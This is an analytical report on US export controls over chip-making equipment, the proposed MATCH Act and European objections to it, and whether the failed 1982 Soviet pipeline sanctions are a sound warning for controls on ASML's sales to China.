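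Washington wanted further restrictions, including limits on servicing machines that Chinese factories already had. In October 2023 it claimed control over some older DUV machines that contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. In July 2024 American officials told the allies that they were considering using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. ASML's shares fell about a tenth the day this was reported.

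In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its export licensing to the older DUV machines over which the United States had claimed jurisdiction the previous year. ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for permission to export them. The Dutch government attributed the change to its own security assessment, so the American threat may not have caused it. The change gave the United States broader allied controls and returned the decision over Dutch machines to the Netherlands.

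The Commerce Department issued the new foreign direct product rule (FDPR) for chip-making equipment on 2 December 2024. A machine could meet the rule's technology condition just by containing a chip made with American technology, as almost any modern machine does. The department exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, France and Britain, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

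The exemption depended on the countries having comparable controls of their own. Washington had used a similar arrangement in February 2022, when it applied the FDPR to Russia but exempted allies that adopted matching restrictions. The 2024 terms still allowed differences. Dutch and Japanese officials made their own licensing decisions and did not control every machine, part or repair that the United States did.

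### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give allies a deadline for removing the differences between their export controls and America's. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. The bill's supporters want to stop China from buying foreign machines that American companies may not sell, and to end what they consider unfair competition.

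Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the House of Representatives on 2 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restricted five named Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

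The committee worked from a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which would create two kinds of control. The first would apply to "key chokepoint" equipment anywhere in China or another country of concern, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. Equipment would qualify if no country of concern makes a comparable product in high volume. Officials would also have to include certain categories, such as DUV lithography machines. The bill covers parts and software as well as complete machines.

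The second control would cover nearly any item subject to American export rules if it was going to a plant that makes advanced chips, to certain Chinese chipmakers already under American restrictions, or to a Chinese maker of chip-making equipment. Existing plants in China owned by non-Chinese companies, such as Samsung and TSMC, would be exempt.

For both controls, officials would normally refuse licences to export. The timetable in the committee text is as follows:

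- Within 90 days of enactment, American agencies would review which equipment and factories need controls. They would start talks with allied governments immediately.
- After 120 days, they would report to Congress on the talks, including any incentives that might persuade allies to agree.
- By day 240, they would have to certify that every allied country making the equipment had adopted controls with the "same practical effect", or list those that had not. The Commerce Department could extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

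If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would have to apply its own controls to equipment leaving that country. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines through the FDPR or through their American content, even if that was a tiny share of their value. It could also restrict what foreign companies did with American components. ASML is exposed to such restrictions because its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for ASML's lithography machines. The Commerce Department would write to the heads of the affected companies to explain their obligations and the penalties.

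An ally could end the American controls by adopting equivalent ones. If Washington later found that the ally had materially weakened its controls, it would have to restore the American ones within 60 days. The law would expire after five years.

The bill also covers machines that Chinese factories have already bought. These need regular maintenance, so limiting servicing could reduce China's output before they wear out. An earlier version would have banned servicing, but the committee text requires a licence. It defines servicing to include repairs, remote software updates, training and troubleshooting advice. The licence may be hard to get, because officials would have to certify to Congress each year that they review servicing applications under the same standard as export applications, which is a presumption of refusal.

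By December the bill's sponsors were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported this on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed and that they might release the full package within days. The negotiated version reportedly gives allies 150 days, as the original bill did, and keeps the licence requirement for servicing.

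The annual defence bill is a promising route for the MATCH Act because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, but the Act's inclusion is not guaranteed. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip measure from the defence bill. As of 4 December 2026 neither chamber had passed the new package, so the MATCH Act was still a proposal.

ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue from China, according to Faisal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The two figures agree if ASML's annual revenue is about $45 billion. The loss could be smaller, because the MATCH Act exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China and some of ASML's sales may fall outside the equipment categories it covers.

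### European objections and countermeasures

The Dutch government objected well before the bill was added to the defence package. In June 2026 Dutch ministers travelled to Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as irritated after he met his American counterpart.

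By November the Dutch government had hardened its position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) attributed the objection to sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. The cabinet also sought help in Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*.

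EU trade ministers met on 30 November, and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, joined them by video that afternoon to discuss transatlantic trade, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, defended Europe's controls that day as "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). If he is right, the MATCH Act would add little to European security. Its sponsors would answer that even full compliance with the Dutch rules allows sales they want to stop.

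The EU shared Washington's security aim but warned it against coercive measures on European equipment makers, according to the German news agency report *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (dpa-AFX, 2026). The phrase "agreed not imposed" in the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) summarizes the disagreement. The EU objects to Washington setting the terms and the deadline, but it may still accept tighter controls that its own governments negotiate.

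The Munich Eye's *EU concerned over US legislation impacting chip industry* reported on 4 December that the bill had also been a prominent topic in France, at a meeting of the European Tech Creators Coalition in the Élysée Palace, the French president's official residence. The dispute had so spread beyond the Netherlands, but a discussion at an industry meeting commits the French government to much less than the Dutch rejection commits the Netherlands.

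If diplomacy fails, two EU legal instruments could apply. One is the 1996 blocking statute, adopted against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. It also stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for the damage they suffer. The European Commission would have to add the MATCH Act to the annex, and the European Parliament and member governments could object.

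Under the statute, ASML could face penalties in the Netherlands for obeying Washington and in the United States for disobeying it. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm its interests. The statute has a poor record of keeping companies in a market. In 2018 the Commission added renewed American sanctions on Iran to the statute's annex, but the French oil company Total and many other large European firms left Iran anyway to keep access to American customers and banks.

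The other option is the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. It lets the EU respond when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state adopt a particular policy. The MATCH Act seems to fit that description, since it would apply American controls to Dutch exports unless the Netherlands changed its own controls. Responses can include tariffs, limits on access to public contracts and restrictions on services, investment or exports. These would put pressure on the United States directly, whereas the blocking statute leaves European companies facing conflicting demands from two governments.

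The process is slow. The Commission has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then normally have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. They decide by qualified majority, so no single country could block the decision and the Netherlands could not make it alone. The EU must also seek a negotiated solution before it retaliates. If the Commission waited for the MATCH Act to become law and then took the full four months, a finding of coercion would take about six months, which is before the 240-day deadline in the committee text but after the 150-day deadline reported for the defence bill. The Commission could start earlier, because the instrument also covers threats of coercion.

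## Whether the failure of 1982 is a sound warning about chips

The warning from 1982 is an argument by analogy. Washington applied export controls to allied companies, allied governments ordered the companies to deliver anyway, and Washington dropped the controls within five months. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) also extends U.S. controls to allied companies, such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, so using it against them risks the same defiance from their governments. The argument holds only if the causes of the 1982 failure are still present.

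### Who draws lessons from 1982

In *The Lessons of Reagan's Pipeline Crisis for Competing with China*, Romanow and Inboden (2022) argue that the Reagan administration sacrificed NATO unity without achieving any of its other aims, such as denying Moscow hard currency and Western technology. They blame the administration for underestimating how much the allies wanted the pipeline and for expecting them to bear more of the cost than the United States would. For dealing with China, they advise sharing the cost, offering allies a way out and building agreement before acting.

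They do not conclude that Washington should avoid chip controls, and they praise the denial of EUV lithography machines to China because it hit a weak point without unduly hurting friendly economies. They wrote six months before the October 2022 controls and do not discuss the foreign direct product rule. The Dutch government blocked the EUV machines through its own licensing, so this example supports negotiated controls more than extraterritorial ones.

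Nephew, a former State Department sanctions official, applies the lessons of 1982 to sanctions on countries such as Iran and Russia, not to chips. He faults the Reagan administration for never explaining how its sanctions would help Poland, for disagreeing internally about their purpose, and for failing to foresee that allied governments would resist even where companies gave in. He credits it with targeting a real Soviet weakness, the need for hard currency and foreign technology.

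Two works compare the 1982 sanctions with the FDPR directly. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom and the controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno conclude that conditions for allied cooperation are mostly worse now. Voetelink compares the legal grounds in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (2023). Neither work compares General Electric's rotors with the parts of a lithography machine, or grain sales with chip sales, so those parallels rest on separate evidence about each period.

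### Soviet turbines and Chinese chips

The Soviet Union could have run its pipeline with fewer turbines than planned, and eventually with turbines of its own. Chinese chipmakers have found a similar way around the ban on EUV machines by repeating the printing steps on older DUV machines, up to four times for the most difficult layers. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was selling 7-nanometre chips made this way in 2022. TSMC has since reached the more advanced 3-nanometre generation.

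In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50 per cent more than TSMC's, and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. They put China's output at 1–2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry.

China also still depends on foreign machines. ASML makes all the world's EUV machines and about 90 per cent of immersion DUV machines, the type that SMIC uses for its best chips. SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine, but its makers designed it for 28-nanometre chips. So far, China has mostly replaced one kind of ASML machine with another, whereas Soviet engineers were developing a substitute for the Western turbine itself. The Soviet task was also easier because a turbine that was good enough in 1984 would still move gas ten years later, but a chipmaker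 that reaches today's standard soon falls behind unless it keeps improving.

Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to China's advantages over the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, and they obtained a great deal of it, but Soviet industry used it poorly because factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Chinese companies have competed abroad and mastered foreign technology in industries such as solar panels and batteries.

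Chinese companies can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. An expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 of the Nvidia chips then available to it to do the work of 1,000 better ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones after training it on fewer and less advanced chips. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that scarcity is speeding up Chinese innovation. That is hard to establish because no one knows how far Chinese companies would have got with free access to EUV machines.

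China therefore seems less able than the Soviet Union was to replace the missing goods soon, though it seems to have a better chance of doing so eventually. The 1982 controls would have needed to hold for a year or two to delay the pipeline. Controls on chip-making machines have to hold for much longer, which makes allied cooperation more important.

### What defiance would cost a company

The companies that defied Washington in 1982 lost access only to American oil and gas equipment and technology, and some of them had American rotors in stock.

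ASML would find it harder to defy Washington than European companies did in 1982. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California, and Washington could stop their export under ordinary American law. A Dutch order to deliver would not help ASML obtain them. In 1982 Alsthom-Atlantique offered a French source of rotors, and ASML would need a comparable supplier of light sources outside the United States.

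European economies have also become more exposed to American pressure. Nephew found that the share of American foreign investment in Britain, France and Germany had fallen from nearly 30 per cent to barely 15 per cent by 2017, while those countries' own investments in the United States had grown considerably. A rupture would hurt both sides, but Europe relatively more. When Washington renewed its sanctions on Iran in 2018, even the European Investment Bank, the EU's own lender, refused to do business there; about 30 per cent of its outstanding debt was in dollars.

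ASML, however, has leverage that John Brown lacked. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (2025), argue that ASML's machines give Europe great power over the chip supply chain. If Washington cut ASML off completely, it would endanger the supply of machines to TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, so a threat to withhold particular parts is more believable than a threat to ruin the company.

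In the longer term, companies could escape American controls by removing American technology from their products. Lind and Mastanduno report that this happened with commercial satellites, where American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005 as foreign manufacturers designed out American parts to avoid export controls. Teter, in *Out of Control* (2026), a law journal comment on the FDPR, expects a similar reaction because anyone who builds a factory with American equipment now risks new limits on where its products can go.

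Chip companies would find this much harder than satellite makers did, because the FDPR can cover products made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. ASML would gain little by replacing Cymer's light sources alone, since its machines would still contain chips made with American technology. The rule's breadth discourages companies from removing only some of their American technology, but it also increases the reward for any supplier that can do without it altogether. Chinese companies have the strongest reason to try, and some already are.

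### The legal ground

Voetelink, a Dutch specialist in export control law, considers the FDPR lawful in principle. He accepts the European Communities' 1982 argument that goods have no nationality, but justifies the rule on national security grounds under the protective principle. Washington could hardly use that defence in 1982 because it had presented the June rule as a foreign policy measure. It has based recent versions of the FDPR at least partly on national security, and Voetelink suggests it may have learned to do so from the pipeline dispute.

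The change could matter in an allied court, because the Dutch court that ruled against the American position in 1982 left room for this defence. A court hearing a similar case about ASML would have a harder decision.

Voetelink's support has limits. The principle traditionally covers acts such as espionage and counterfeiting, and he calls developing AI with advanced chips "a far cry" from these. He finds the 2022 rules on China hard to reconcile with it, although he thinks China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military strengthens the American case. He wants Washington to explain more precisely how each control protects American security, because a state that defines its security too broadly could justify almost anything. Writing in 2023, he noted that other governments had hardly protested and that their silence could be mistaken for consent. The Dutch have since rejected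 the MATCH Act, which makes that mistake less likely.

Teter argues that some versions of the rule probably violate international law already, or soon will. Teter mainly objects to the versions tied to the Entity List, including the Huawei rule, because they can cover harmless goods such as cars and old laptops. A World Trade Organization panel held in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that states must invoke national security in good faith. Teter doubts that a ban on selling ordinary consumer goods to hundreds of commercial companies meets that standard.

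Washington has also bargained with these controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November it suspended this rule for a year, after China agreed to halt its own restrictions on rare earth metals. Teter takes this as evidence that the purpose was economic.

This criticism is less of a problem for controls on advanced chips and lithography machines, because they identify particular goods as security threats, and Teter expects international law to defer to such rules. An allied government could still question the motive for these controls by pointing to the commercial aims of the MATCH Act's supporters.

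An ally would have trouble getting a legal ruling. Teter points out that the International Court of Justice could not hear a case without American consent, and that the United States has disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking new judges. American courts usually defer to the government on national security. But allied governments acted without waiting for a ruling in 1982, and a stronger American legal case would not prevent them from doing so now.

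### The costs that Washington bears

In 1982, Europeans complained about American grain sales to the Soviet Union. A similar complaint is harder to make about chip-making machines, because the United States restricted its own manufacturers before asking its allies to do the same.

That may not persuade the allies. Nephew recalls that American officials made a similar argument about Iran, telling other governments that the United States had already given up its own trade there. Those governments were unconvinced because they were facing new losses, while the American losses were long past. They cared more about whether Washington would treat all of them alike. The Dutch could object on the same grounds that the MATCH Act exempts existing Samsung and TSMC factories in China while ASML loses customers.

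American policy on the chips themselves has been less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of chip-design software and of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno argue that trading controls for concessions undermines their military purpose. It also lets allies revive the grain complaint by asking why ASML should give up Chinese sales if Nvidia does not have to.

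Washington could answer that a chip-making machine is different because it produces chips for years, whereas selling finished chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. This is reasonable, but the Dutch would have to accept a distinction that also favours an American company. They might have less reason to complain if Congress banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, which Faisal reported in December 2026 it was moving to do.

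### Whether the allies share the aim

CoCom had advantages that today's controls lack. Its members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 per cent of their total trade. They met regularly and applied their decisions at the same time. Lind and Mastanduno think the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it covered a narrow range of militarily important goods. In 1978 an American defence official estimated that controls on electronics had helped keep the United States two to five years ahead.

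Discipline weakened as relations with Moscow improved. In the 1970s members, including the United States, asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The United States let one of its companies sell grinding machines that probably helped the Soviet Union make more accurate missiles. In the most notorious breach, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union milling machines that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

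Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation on China to be harder. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. China is a direct military concern for Japan but not for the Netherlands. There is also no equivalent of CoCom, so Washington negotiates with one government at a time, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile machines.

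The comparison with CoCom partly favours the chip controls, though. CoCom's controls did not cover the pipeline equipment, whereas the Netherlands and Japan already restrict advanced chip-making machines under their own laws. The present disagreement is about how far the controls should go and who decides. The United States also has fewer governments to persuade, because so few countries make the machines.

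This limited agreement could break down if the controls keep growing. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" of restricted technology behind a high fence, but it widened the restrictions in 2023 and 2024. A former official described to Lind and Mastanduno a daily battle to keep the yard small. CoCom's members had faced similar American pressure to restrict ordinary personal computers. Lind and Mastanduno still advise against a new CoCom, because a formal organisation would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between the United States and China.

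### Allied compliance since 2019

The best evidence against the warning is that allies and their companies have mostly done what Washington wanted. TSMC cut off Huawei, and the Netherlands and Japan imposed controls on chip-making machines. No ally has responded as France did in 1982, when it requisitioned Dresser's compressors.

In *Provocative, but Effective?*, an undergraduate paper on three sanctions disputes, Lee argues that European compliance depends on whether Europe sees the same threat as the United States and on how much it would lose by defying the sanctions. Europe resisted the sanctions Congress passed in 1996 against foreign companies in Cuba because it saw little threat from Cuba and knew that President Clinton was reluctant to enforce the law. On chips, Europe partly shares the American view of the threat and would lose a lot by defying the controls. If Lee is right, this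 would favour at least some compliance.

This compliance may have been reluctant. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", and described the extraterritorial controls as "hammers in the background" that would strain diplomatic relations if used. Washington exempted Dutch exports from the 2024 equipment rule, so it is not known how the Dutch government would react if Washington applied the FDPR to ASML over Dutch objections, as the MATCH Act could require.

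Early compliance was also a poor guide in 1982, when companies complied at first and governments took several weeks to stop them. In 2019, Nephew thought that Europe was complying mainly because it had little choice, and that its leaders were looking for ways to become less vulnerable. He warned that the United States was giving its allies a common interest with its adversaries by threatening them with sanctions.

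A revolt might still spread less easily than in 1982. Several European governments then had companies working on the same pipeline, whereas the MATCH Act mainly threatens one European company. Bradford and colleagues expect the EU to keep relying largely on national measures in technology disputes, even as it tries to develop a common strategy. EU trade ministers showed solidarity with the Netherlands in November 2026, but they have not yet had to give anything up for it.

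### The case for tighter equipment controls

Supporters of tighter controls think waiting for the allies is also dangerous. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that the gap between the first American controls and the Dutch extension of September 2024 gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile machines. In 2024 ASML sold nearly $12 billion of goods to China, more than a third of its revenue. They estimate that these sales included about 90 immersion DUV machines. If they are right, the patience that Romanow and Inboden recommend can defeat the purpose of a control.

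Fedasiuk and Torres want export rules to depend on what a machine can do, because buyers can claim to need it for ordinary chips and then use it for advanced ones. They would normally refuse licences for advanced lithography machines to anyone in China, and would stop ASML from servicing machines there that can make near-frontier chips. They admit that this would cause "deep diplomatic friction" with the Netherlands, so they want Washington to extend the FDPR to Dutch machines only after exhausting diplomacy. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also argue that Washington must rally its partners.

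Their figures suggest that a ban on new lithography machines would come late. They calculate that the machines bought in 2024 alone could process several million wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. Huawei was aiming to make only 1.6 million of its main AI chips in 2026, and each wafer holds many chips. The calculation assumes that the machines run almost constantly, and Chinese factories also need them for ordinary chips. Even so, a shortage of these machines is unlikely to limit Huawei's production in the near future.

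Restrictions on servicing could have a quicker effect, because the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months and ASML often provides it. But they would also come closest to repeating the mistake of 1982, because ASML sold many of these machines with maintenance and software updates included. Washington would again be asking a European company to break contracts it had signed lawfully.
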